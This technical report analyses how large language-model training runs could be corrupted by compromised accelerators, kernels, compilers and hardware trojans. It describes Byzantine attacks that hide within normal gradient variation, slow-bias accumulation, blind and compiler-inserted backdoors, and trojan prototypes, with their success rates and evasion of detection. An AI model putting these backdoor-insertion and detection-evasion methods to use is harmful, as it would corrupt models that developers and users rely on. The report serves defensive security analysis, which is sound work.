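Errors in Adam's running averages of the gradient (*m*) and its square (*v*) spread similarly. The GPU that holds them calculates a wrong update and sends the resulting weight to every replica. If *v* is too large, the weight hardly moves, and if it is too small, the weight moves too far. With typical settings, an error in *m* mostly disappears within a few dozen steps, while one in *v* can last for thousands.

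### When a checkpoint preserves the error

A checkpoint preserves any errors in the master weights and optimizer state, but it normally leaves out activations and gradients.

Large runs restart often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every 2.8 hours. Within hours, a restart would often erase tampering that exists only in a GPU's working memory, but a corrupted master weight could return after every restart.

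Returning to an earlier checkpoint, known as a rollback, removes the corruption only if the checkpoint is older than the fault. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and a master weight changes at step 10,400. If engineers notice at step 10,700, they can return to step 10,000 and lose 700 steps. If they notice at step 12,500, the latest two checkpoints already contain the error. They still have to return to step 10,000, which they can do only if they have kept that checkpoint and can work out when the problem began.

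A faulty GPU can contaminate more checkpoints before engineers identify the problem if the fault rarely causes a visible disturbance in the loss. Zheng and colleagues estimated that one checkpoint would be contaminated if these disturbances occurred about once in 100 steps, and at least ten if they occurred once in 10,000 steps.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that most of the silent corruption they found at ByteDance did not trigger NaN or infinity alarms. When their system confirms an error, it reports the faulty GPU so that engineers can restart from the previous checkpoint. This works well if confirmation comes quickly, but Elsen and colleagues recommend going back far enough to be confident that the checkpoint is clean.

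A rollback also leaves the cause in place. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in six of them, at different points, because a defective GPU was still in use. Tampered firmware could corrupt the run again after every rollback, so the operator has to remove the affected machine as well as restore the weights.

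Averaging checkpoints can dilute an error that occurs late in training. Meta produced its final pretrained model by averaging several checkpoints from the end of the run. With ten checkpoints weighted equally, averaging would reduce the error in a changed weight to a tenth of its size if only one checkpoint contained it, but would not help if all ten did.

### What storage checksums prove

Storage systems can save a checksum with each file and recalculate it when they read the file. A match is good evidence that the data did not change accidentally in storage, but it doesn't show that the weights were correct when saved. If a master weight changed at step 10,400, the checkpoint from step 11,000 would contain the wrong value and have a valid checksum.

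An ordinary checksum is also weak protection against an intruder who can alter the file, because the intruder may be able to replace the checksum too. A digital signature is stronger if the intruder can't access the signing key, but it too detects only changes made after signing.

Operators could learn more by comparing successive checkpoints. At a learning rate of 0.00008, Adam would normally move a weight by no more than about 0.08 in 1,000 steps, so a jump of 0.15 would stand out. Near the end of Meta's schedule, that limit would fall to about 0.0008. The comparison would miss changes within the normal range, and a sudden large gradient could cause a false alarm, but it would work in a sharded run without a second copy of the master weights.

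| Component corrupted | How far the error spreads | How long it lasts | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in one replica | To all replicas, at 1/128 of its size | One wrong update, with after-effects in Adam's averages | Repeating the calculation |
| Huge or NaN gradient in one replica | To every weight through clipping | One lost step, or until a rollback if NaN reaches the weights | Alarms for the gradient norm and NaN |
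| Activation | Through the tensor group and pipeline, then into that replica's gradients | One step, apart from a small change in the weights | Repeating the calculation; sometimes a jump in the loss |
| Working weight in one replica | Through that replica's calculations | Until the next all-gather | Comparing working copies during the step |
| Master weight in one full replica, without sharding | Mainly within that replica | Until engineers restore the replica; a checkpoint made from it would spread the error | Comparing checksums between replicas |
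| Master weight in a sharded run | To all replicas at full strength | Until training reverses it or a rollback removes it | A checksum between updates, or a comparison with an earlier checkpoint |
| Adam's averages in a sharded run | To all replicas through wrong updates | Dozens to thousands of steps, including after a restart | A checksum between updates |
| Checkpoint file after saving | To every replica that loads it | From the next restart until a rollback to a clean file | A storage checksum for accidents; a signature for tampering |

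## Small, sustained gradient errors from compromised accelerators or kernels

Averaging shrinks an error in one replica's gradient, but a compromised accelerator could repeat a small error at every step. Research on Byzantine-robust learning examines how much harm this can do. It assumes that some workers in a training run are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything because of a fault or an attack. Each worker computes a whole gradient, so in a cluster like Meta's, a worker corresponds to one of the 128 replicas rather than a single GPU.

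### Why one worker can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no average, weighted or unweighted, can withstand even one Byzantine worker if there is no limit on what it can send. The proof is short. Suppose three honest workers report gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for a weight, and the attacker who controls a fourth wants the average to be −5. The fourth worker sends −23:

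(0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 23) / 4 = −5.

The same calculation works for every weight at once. An attacker needs to know the other gradients to hit an exact target, but can ruin the step by sending any huge number. Clipping the averaged gradient limits its norm but keeps its direction, which the attacker would still largely control. However, an operator who records gradient norms would see the sudden increase.

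### Krum, the median and trimmed mean

Robust rules replace the average with a statistic that extreme values cannot move far. Suppose five workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 50, and the last worker is bad. The average of the other four is 1.075.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all five values | 10.86 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 1.13 |
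| Krum | Picks the value closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

The median and trimmed mean treat each weight separately, whereas Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in the same paper, compares whole gradients. With *n* workers, of which up to *f* are bad, Krum adds up each gradient's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the gradient with the lowest total. It counts only near neighbours because two bad workers could together defeat a rule that used distances to all the others. One would send an extreme gradient to shift the centre, and the other would send a gradient at the new centre.

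Krum's guarantee requires *n*, the number of workers, to be greater than 2*f* + 2, where *f* is the number of bad ones, so nearly half can be bad. The honest gradients must also be close together compared with their size. If one of 128 workers is bad, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one to be less than about a sixteenth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches help meet this condition. MultiKrum, which uses several gradients instead of one, often works better in practice, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

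The theory does not fit a sharded cluster perfectly. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers faults that hit different workers for different weights, and proves that neither the mean nor Krum is robust to them. Such faults could occur if an attacker controlled one server in each of Meta's 128 replicas, spread evenly over the 16 pipeline stages. Every replica's gradient would then be partly wrong, so Krum would have no clean gradient to choose. If each server falsified only the gradients for its own layers, just 8 of the 128 values for any weight would be wrong, and the median could still tolerate them.

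Robust rules can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. The median reached only 75% accuracy because it ignored the gradients from all but the two most common digits. The same problem arises when a few rare examples produce very large gradients, which they note is typical of language tasks. A language model trained with the median might therefore learn less from rare text than it should.

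Large training runs sum gradients as they pass between machines, so no machine normally has all 128 versions. An operator would have to replace that step to use any of these rules.

### Errors that stay within normal variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can succeed without sending values far from the honest ones, contrary to the assumption behind early robust rules. Honest workers send different values because they process different data, so a group of bad workers can all deviate in the same direction by an amount within that normal variation.

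The bad workers can control the median only if enough honest values happen to fall even further from the mean than theirs. With 24 bad workers out of 50, two honest values must do so. Under a normal distribution, this lets the bad workers deviate by about 1.75σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. For one bad worker among 128, the same calculation gives zero, so a lone worker cannot take over the median in this way. Krum is weaker here because it uses a single worker's gradient and may choose the bad one.

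The experiments used small image classifiers and 51 workers. With 20% of the workers bad and a deviation of 1σ, a CIFAR-10 model that normally reached 59.6% accuracy lost 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan (a combination of Krum and a trimmed mean), 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. With only 5% of the workers bad, the model lost 33% under Krum.

For backdoors, 12 of the 51 workers were bad, or 24%, and the permitted deviation was only 0.2σ. The trigger was a bright square of 5 by 5 pixels:

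| Aggregation rule | Attack success, MNIST digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, MNIST digits | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the deviation with honest values. In the test that damaged an MNIST model, 24% of the workers deviated by 1.5σ, which moved the average by only 0.36σ. This helps ordinary training clusters, which use plain averaging, but only if the attacker chooses a small deviation. When Baruch and colleagues allowed a deviation of 1σ in another backdoor test on MNIST, the attack succeeded on every triggered image under plain averaging, and accuracy on clean images was 95.6%.

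The malicious workers in these tests had to retrain the model with the backdoor after every round. They did not need access to the honest workers' data, because they could estimate the normal variation from their own data.

### How a small bias accumulates

A constant error adds up in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, while independent random errors partly cancel and grow only with √*T*. Suppose one of 128 replicas adds a constant σ to its gradient for some weight, where σ is the random variation between replicas. At each step, the average contains a bias of σ/128 = 0.008σ and random noise of σ/√128 = 0.088σ. The bias is a small fraction of the noise, so it would be very hard to see in a single step. After *T* steps the totals are

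bias: *T*σ/128  noise: σ√(*T*/128).

The bias equals the noise after 128 steps and is ten times as large after 12,800. With a deviation of 0.2σ, they are equal after 3,200 steps, still early in a run of 1.2 million.

Adam makes a steady bias more effective because it divides by the typical gradient size, which is mostly noise in this example. The bias then moves the weight by about 0.008/0.088, or 9%, of the learning rate at each step. At Meta's peak learning rate of 0.00008, the weight would drift by about 0.07 in 10,000 steps, compared with about 0.008 from the noise. This is a large change, since many weights are around 0.01.

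These totals assume that nothing pushes back. In reality, moving a weight away from its best value usually raises the loss, and the gradient then pulls the weight back. Near the best value *w*\*, the pull is *h*(*w* − *w*\*), where *h* is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. With a constant bias *b*, the weight settles where the two forces cancel:

*h*(*w* − *w*\*) + *b* = 0, so *w* = *w*\* − *b*/*h*.

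The table shows the size of the displacement for a bias of 0.001 under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvature *h* | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 0 (flat) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

In the sharply curved direction, the weight stops moving almost at once. In the flat one, it drifts for as long as the bias continues. (In a real run, weight decay would eventually stop it. With Adam and a decay strength of 0.1, the limit in the earlier example would be about 0.9, which is too loose to offer much protection.)

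This makes slow bias a poor tool for sabotage. Sabotage has to raise the loss, and training counteracts changes that raise it. A backdoor could in principle use a direction that barely changes the loss on ordinary text but changes it sharply on text that contains the trigger. Training on clean data would then do little to counteract the bias, but the attacker would have to find that direction in a space of billions of weights.

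### Rules that remember earlier steps

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean look at each step separately, so they cannot recognise a worker that always leans the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in some training problems, every rule without a memory leaves a permanent error in the loss of at least the order of

δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of bad workers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ is the smallest curvature. The bound agrees with the calculation above. A displacement of *b*/*h* raises the loss by *b*²/2*h*, and bad workers can hide a bias whose square is about δσ². As the curvature approaches zero, the possible error has no limit.

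The theorem applies only when there are at least 4(1 + log *T*) bad workers, where *T* is the number of steps. If the logarithm is natural, that is about 60 workers for 1.2 million steps, so the theorem does not show that one or two bad replicas could do this.

The remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its own gradients. If the average covers about 100 steps, the random variation between honest workers falls roughly tenfold. A constant deviation of 0.2σ doesn't shrink, so it now equals about two of the smaller standard deviations, and a robust rule is much more likely to remove it.

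Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker averages with centred clipping, which starts from the previous step's result and moves it towards each worker's gradient, but caps how far any one worker can move it. They tested several rules on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 workers, of which 5 were bad in most attacks and 11 in one. Centred clipping with worker averages did best in almost every test, and against the two attacks designed to hide within normal variation it performed almost as well as training without an attack.

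In a cluster like Meta's, each GPU would need to store a running average for about 3.2 billion weights, which takes 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. The method also depends on the same workers staying bad. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the bad group changes at every step, their lower bound applies to every rule, even those with memory. Large runs restart often and may assign machines to different replicas, so an operator would need to keep records by physical machine.

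### Results on language models

Nearly all of this theory was tested on small image classifiers. *Go With The Flow* (2025), a paper on training language models over unreliable computers, called work on Byzantine workers in that setting "non-existent". Two papers from 2026 have begun to address this.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studies pipeline parallelism, in which bad workers can corrupt the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers, called stages. Robust averaging doesn't protect these values because they aren't averaged across workers. Instead, trusted computers between the stages keep a running average of normal activations and gradients, and flag any worker whose output strays too far from it. The team trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 workers, and in the main tests 25% of the workers at each stage were bad.

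Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the monitors caught the attacks that raised the loss most, but sometimes missed weak ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the missed attacks barely affect training. This is reassuring about sabotage, but the tested attacks were designed to disrupt training, and a backdoor can do harm without changing the loss. The method also needs an initial period in which every worker is honest, so if an attacker had altered firmware before the run, its effects would become part of the monitors' baseline.

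The clearest evidence on accumulation in language models comes from watermarking, a harmless use of the same effect. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) considers organisations that jointly fine-tune a model and want to prove later that it learned from their data. Their method, CamoMark, adds a faint statistical pattern to the training text and keeps each update close to the honest ones. The watermark survived when the server used RandEigen, a strong robust aggregation rule that removed most earlier watermarks.

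When 3.3% of the data for a Qwen model was watermarked, the test for the pattern gave a *p*-value of 0.018, meaning that a model without the watermark would score as high about once in 55 tests. With 13.3% watermarked, the *p*-value was 5 × 10^−11. The pattern also survived further fine-tuning on clean data in most tests. Huang and colleagues explain that a small signal is enough if it is consistent, because it builds up over many rounds.

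CamoMark shows that a small signal can survive robust aggregation and end up in a language model. But a watermark only has to shift the model's word choices slightly, which is much easier than making the model respond to a trigger. The organisations in CamoMark also choose their own training text and calculate complete updates from it, and a compromised accelerator can't normally do either.

### A few machines among thousands

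The experiments assume that the attacker controls a large part of the system:

| Experiment | Model | Total workers | Share that deviated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues, damage | Image classifiers | 51 | 20–24% (5% in one test of Krum) |
| Baruch and colleagues, backdoor | Image classifiers | 51 | 24% |
| Karimireddy and colleagues | Image classifier | 25 | 20% or 44% |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Language models | up to 176 | 25% per stage |

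Four compromised servers are 0.2% of a 2,048-server cluster. If each belongs to a different replica, they can affect up to 3.1% of the gradients in the average. Four replicas that each deviate by 1.5σ would move the average by 0.05σ, about an eighth of the 0.36σ in the MNIST test.

An attacker would need about 30 servers, or 1.5% of the cluster, to reach 24% of the replicas. Each server would directly control only about a sixteenth of its replica's weights, though errors in its activations could spread further. An attacker could compromise that many servers through a shared weakness, but three or four isolated machines are well below anything these experiments tested.

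### What a compromised accelerator would have to know

The bad workers in these studies have the whole model and some data, so they can calculate which changes would add a backdoor. An accelerator receives arrays of numbers, called tensors, and a stream of kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation such as a matrix multiplication. The tensors aren't labelled with the layer they belong to or what the text means. Compromised firmware would have to work this out from the sizes and order of the operations, which might change whenever engineers updated the training program.

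The error would then need to point in a useful direction. A constant bias in a random direction requires no knowledge of the model but would achieve almost nothing, because among the 25.6 billion weights that one server works on, a random direction typically has only about 1/160,000 of its length along any particular direction the attacker might want.

Finding the right direction takes a forward and backward pass on text containing the trigger, and one server holds only a sixteenth of the layers needed. The extra work would also show up as delay. In Meta's layout each replica processes 16 sequences per step, so adding one more would increase its work by about 6% and make the other replicas wait at every step. The attacker could do the calculation elsewhere, but would need recent copies of the weights and a way to send instructions to the device.

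Sabotage avoids most of these problems. A device can reverse or enlarge its gradients without understanding them, although averaging then dilutes the damage.

### The same tampered library on every machine

A tampered kernel library or compiler would cause a common-mode compromise, in which every replica makes the same error and the average contains all of it instead of 1/128. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean would all fail to filter it out, because they rely on an honest majority. An attacker could do this by altering a single file that the operator copies to thousands of machines.

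Baruch and colleagues included a test that resembles this case. They shifted every parameter in all 51 workers by the same number of standard deviations, with plain averaging:

| Shift in every worker | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

With 128 replicas, a shared bias larger than 0.088σ exceeds the random noise in a single step. A much smaller bias would exceed the noise over a long run.

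Shared code has other advantages for an attacker. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) rates poisoned code as the kind of backdoor attack with the most potential victims, because so many projects use the same low-level libraries. Code that runs at a higher level than a kernel can also monitor what the training program is doing.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) demonstrated this with malicious code in a training program's loss calculation. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the run or the finished model, and knows only the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data. As the model trains, the code uses each batch to create examples containing the backdoor trigger, and automatically balances the backdoor against the main task.

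ResNet18, trained from scratch on ImageNet, classified 99% of triggered images as the attacker's chosen label, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 65.3%. A language test used RoBERTa, a small text model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attack aimed to make the model label any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. It did so for 98% of such reviews, compared with 53% without the attack, and ordinary accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%.

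The basic attack increases the passes through the model from two to five for each affected batch. Altering only 10% of the batches greatly reduced the extra time and memory. An operator with a reliable baseline might still notice the slowdown, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that running times vary for many ordinary reasons. They also found that the tests in three popular code libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. A company training a large model would probably watch training speed more closely than most users of those libraries do.

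This attack modifies software, but an intruder who reached the host through firmware could make the same change. The backdoor is in the weights, so it remains after the operator replaces the tampered code.

### Compilers that add backdoors

A compiler translates a model into instructions for particular hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a malicious version of TVM, a widely used compiler, that adds a backdoor to the compiled model. The image trigger contains 300 bits of information, too many to guess, and a text trigger based on the spacing of the word "and" did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The backdoor worked every time and did not change the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

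Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, achieved a similar effect with compilers that had not been tampered with. Compilers reorder arithmetic to save time, which slightly changes how the results round. The team designed models that magnify these differences, so that the trigger has no effect before compilation but works afterwards. Across six models and three compilers, the trigger worked every time after compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled models. The team also tested 100 popular public models and found inputs for which compilation changed the answers of 31 of them. Those changes came from near ties between two answers, so they are not evidence of tampering.

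| Work | What the attacker controls | When it acts | Where the backdoor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | The code that calculates the loss | Training | In the weights |
| Clifford and colleagues | The compiler | Deployment | In the compiled program |
| Chen and colleagues | The model, with an honest compiler | Deployment | In a model that becomes harmful when compiled |

Neither compiler paper shows an attack on training. Clifford and colleagues note that attackers could also target the compilation of training programs, but they did not test this. A compromised compiler would process the whole sequence of operations, including the loss, so it would give an attacker much more information than firmware in a single accelerator. A compiler attack on training looks plausible because compiler attacks and training attacks have each worked separately, but a large training program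 is far more complicated than the models in these experiments.

Checking the compiler is difficult. Clifford and colleagues cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can insert a backdoor absent from the program's source code. An operator could instead run some steps with a second, independently written library and compare the results.

The two results would not match exactly even if neither had been tampered with. Chen and colleagues found that every compiled model they tested gave slightly different outputs from the original model, with the largest differences between about 10^−12 and 10^−6. The operator would have to allow some difference, so a small enough bias would pass any single comparison. Averaging the differences over many comparisons could reveal a constant bias, because random rounding differences tend to cancel.

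## Prototype hardware trojans and allegations of tampered chips

An operator who replaced every compiler and library with a clean version would still depend on the chips that run them. Since 2018, researchers have designed several hardware trojans for machine-learning accelerators, and two of the four prototypes below ran on real hardware. All four act on a model that has already been trained, so they aren't evidence that a malicious circuit could change what a model learns.

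### Triggers, payloads and ways in

A trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the change it then makes. According to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), a trigger can be always active, but most stealthy trojans activate only under rare conditions. A combinational trigger fires when certain signals inside the chip occur together. A sequential trigger fires after a series of events, such as a counter reaching a set number.

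Many organisations handle a chip before it reaches a data centre, and *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to add a trojan along the way. The designer could alter the design files, or an outsider could intercept them on their way between companies. A supplier could hide the trojan in a licensed circuit block, a ready-made part that other companies build into their own chips. The factory could change the circuit before making it. Later, someone assembling a server could add a component to its circuit board.

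A trojan in the original design or a licensed design block would be in every chip made from it, and could compromise them all in the same way. A trojan added at assembly might affect only selected shipments.

Hardware trojans can work in manufactured chips. *CRESS* (2026) describes a microcontroller that the researchers Hepp and Sigl had made with four trojans, one of which leaks data through the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The microcontroller was a small research chip, not an AI accelerator.

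### Four prototypes for machine learning

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) considered a chip with a trained network built permanently into its circuits. The attacker works somewhere in the supply chain and can read every weight from the design. The trojan detects the internal values that one chosen image produces, then changes the outputs of a few neurons so that the network misclassifies that image.

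Clements and Lao simulated this in software with two seven-layer image classifiers. In the fifth layer of the digit classifier, changing 0.03% of the neurons, or about two of 5,880, made the network give some wrong answer to the chosen image every time. Forcing a particular wrong answer took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons, and worked 99% of the time. (The abstract gives the 0.03% figure for a particular answer, but the results table gives it for any wrong answer.) The network's answers to all the ordinary test images stayed the same. They didn't build the circuit or measure its size, and their trigger is a single image rather than a pattern that works on many.

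Warnecke and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which the chip is made before the model. They used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and added a trojan to a commercial accelerator design from the chip company Xilinx. The trojan stays inactive until the attacker has obtained the victim's model, worked out a backdoor and loaded the replacement weights into the trojan. It then monitors the memory addresses from which the accelerator loads weights. When an address is on its list, it substitutes the attacker's weights before the calculation starts. The copy of the model outside the accelerator never changes, so its checksum would still match.

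The target was a traffic-sign classifier, and the trigger was a patch covering 6.25% of the image. The attacker needed no training data, only 30 new photographs of stop signs. In software, changing seven weights gave a 90% attack success rate, but converting the model to 8-bit numbers weakened the backdoor. The team settled on changing 30 weights, which made the classifier label 78.15% of stop-sign images with the patch as right-of-way signs. Changing more weights raised the rate to only about 83%. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and added no delay.

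The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that share fits the roughly 44,000 weights in the classifier's last layer, the only layer the attack changed, rather than the whole network. The team loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. An ordinary chip has fixed circuits, so it would need a hidden way to receive them, and the team did not build one.

*HAMLOCK* divides its backdoor between the model and the chip. The model does most of the trigger recognition, so the circuit can be smaller. The attacker alters one or three neurons so that they produce unusually large values when the trigger is present, and the circuit checks only a few bits of those values. The attack's success rate was 100% with one neuron and 93 to 100% with three. Design software for an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process estimated that the trojan added at most 0.1% to the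 accelerator's area and 3.4% to its power use. Nobody made the chip, and the paper excludes commercial GPUs from its scope.

The most recent prototype doesn't require the attacker to have the model. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tampered with FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit. The trojan counts the inputs that the accelerator has processed, and its most damaging version always chooses the same class from the fifth input onward. This cut accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on CIFAR-10 photographs, about the same as random guessing. The trojan is sabotage rather than a backdoor, since the content of the input doesn't affect when it acts.

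| Prototype | Platform | Added circuitry | What it alters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Software simulation | Not measured | About 2 or 23 neurons in one layer of a digit classifier | 99–100% success on one chosen image |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Commercial accelerator design on an FPGA | 0.24% | 30 weights, inside the accelerator only | 78.15% attack success |
| *HAMLOCK* | Circuit design, not manufactured | Up to 0.1% of area | 1 or 3 neurons in the model, and its final scores | 93–100% attack success |
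| Ahmed and colleagues | FPGA board | Up to 7.49% more of one circuit element | Final scores only | Accuracy as low as 10% |

Researchers have also proposed trojans in memory controllers. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes one that detects particular input images and then adds errors to the values passing between layers. Ahmed and colleagues mention more recent work by Bhuekar on Gemmini, a tool that generates accelerators. In that work, hidden instructions make the hardware flip individual bits of a model's parameters.

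### What a trojan against training would have to add

The first three prototypes depend on a model with fixed weights. Even the Ahmed trojan benefits from a fixed layout, because FINN gives each layer its own circuit and a trojan in the last layer's circuit always receives the final scores. A GPU, however, uses the same circuits for every layer and many different models, and its designers finish it years before anyone decides what those models will be.

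A trojan built into a GPU would therefore need a way to receive instructions once the chip was in use, perhaps through firmware or a program running on the machine. The attacker would have to keep that route open and keep obtaining recent copies of the weights. The memory addresses that Warnecke and colleagues used to identify weights could also change whenever the job restarted.

The trojan would also need a different payload to tamper with training. If the Warnecke trojan ran during training, it would replace weights only in the working copy, so the finished model would keep only the side effects of that change. To leave a backdoor in the model, the trojan would have to change the master weights or push the gradients toward that backdoor over many steps.

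Sharding is less of an obstacle if every chip has the trojan, because the chip holding the target weight could act while the others did nothing. But each chip would still have to identify which slice of the model it held.

A saboteur could use a counter that occasionally corrupted a matrix multiplication. This would work on any model, and engineers might mistake the errors for an accidental fault. The counter would have to cause enough errors to matter, but not so many that the operator removed the chip.

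An attacker could also avoid the problem by building a general weakness into a chip and exploiting it later with software. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes trojans for a small processor core that make it treat every program as having the highest privileges. The designs are complete for 65- and 28-nanometre processes, but nobody manufactured them. A similar flaw in a server's main processor would help an intruder take control of the host and tamper with the training program. The trojan would not need a circuit that could interpret a model, but the intruder would still need to run a program on that server.

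### How well detection works

Functional tests feed the chip many inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A rare trigger easily escapes them. If a trojan waits for one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values per second would need

2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 585 years on average. Ahmed and colleagues found an easier way past FINN's own checks. These test one input at a time and reset the circuit before each test, so a counter set to five never gets there.

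This protection is weaker for a trojan that attacks training, because a steady bias requires frequent errors, and each error could reveal the trojan during testing. The attacker could reduce that risk by keeping the trojan inactive until the chip was in use.

Side-channel comparison measures a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions and looks for differences from a chip known to be clean. No two chips are exactly alike, so normal variation can hide a small trojan. The Ahmed trojan changed power use by no more than 9 milliwatts, on boards that used 1.6 to 2.1 watts. *HAMLOCK* argues that its own trojan would also be too small to find and calls it undetectable, but didn't test this prediction. The comparison is also impossible if the designer or the supplier of a circuit block added the trojan, because then there is no clean chip to compare with.

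Imaging can find a trojan that has never been active. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the images with the design. The best published figure comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues. One group made 40 small changes to the designs of four chips, and the other found 37 of them in the images. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. Current accelerators have much smaller features. *Invisible Inversions* chose its replacement circuits because they look almost the same as the originals in published electron-microscope images.

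Imaging destroys the chip, so an operator can check only a sample. That is enough if every chip has the same trojan, but not if an attacker altered only a few. Suppose 1% of the chips in a large shipment are malicious. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%,

and the operator would have to destroy about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. With only ten malicious chips among 16,384, a sample of 50 would include one about 3% of the time. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes laser imaging as another way to look for inactive trojans.

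Imaging also can't reveal a trojan that was already in the reference design. Someone would have to find it by analysing the circuit. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) tested machine-learning tools made for this purpose on large circuits with trojan-like changes, and the tools failed to detect the changes. Public test circuits are much smaller than real designs, so good results on them may be misleading.

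Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software. This could reveal that the hardware was producing wrong outputs, but it would not identify the trojan.

### Bloomberg's report on Supermicro

The best-known allegation of tampered server hardware has never been confirmed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek claimed in *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the chips gave attackers a way into the servers through the BMC, and that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon.

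Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up article in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the allegedly altered boards for independent examination. The story describes a plausible way to attack a server, but it isn't good evidence that anyone has done so. It concerned access to servers in general, not changes to AI training.

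### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

Nvidia made the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the chip, as reported in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia chips and shutting them down remotely. In its statement, it asked for documents but gave no technical evidence.

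The questions came during a debate in the United States about adding such functions. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Representative Bill Foster said that many chips already had the necessary technology, according to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, an article on the Vietnamese technology site dientuungdung.vn. The bill is not evidence that Nvidia had secretly installed such a feature.

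Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. A social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster then claimed that hardware backdoors in the H20 chip could allow a remote shutdown, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. The article includes no test results for that claim.

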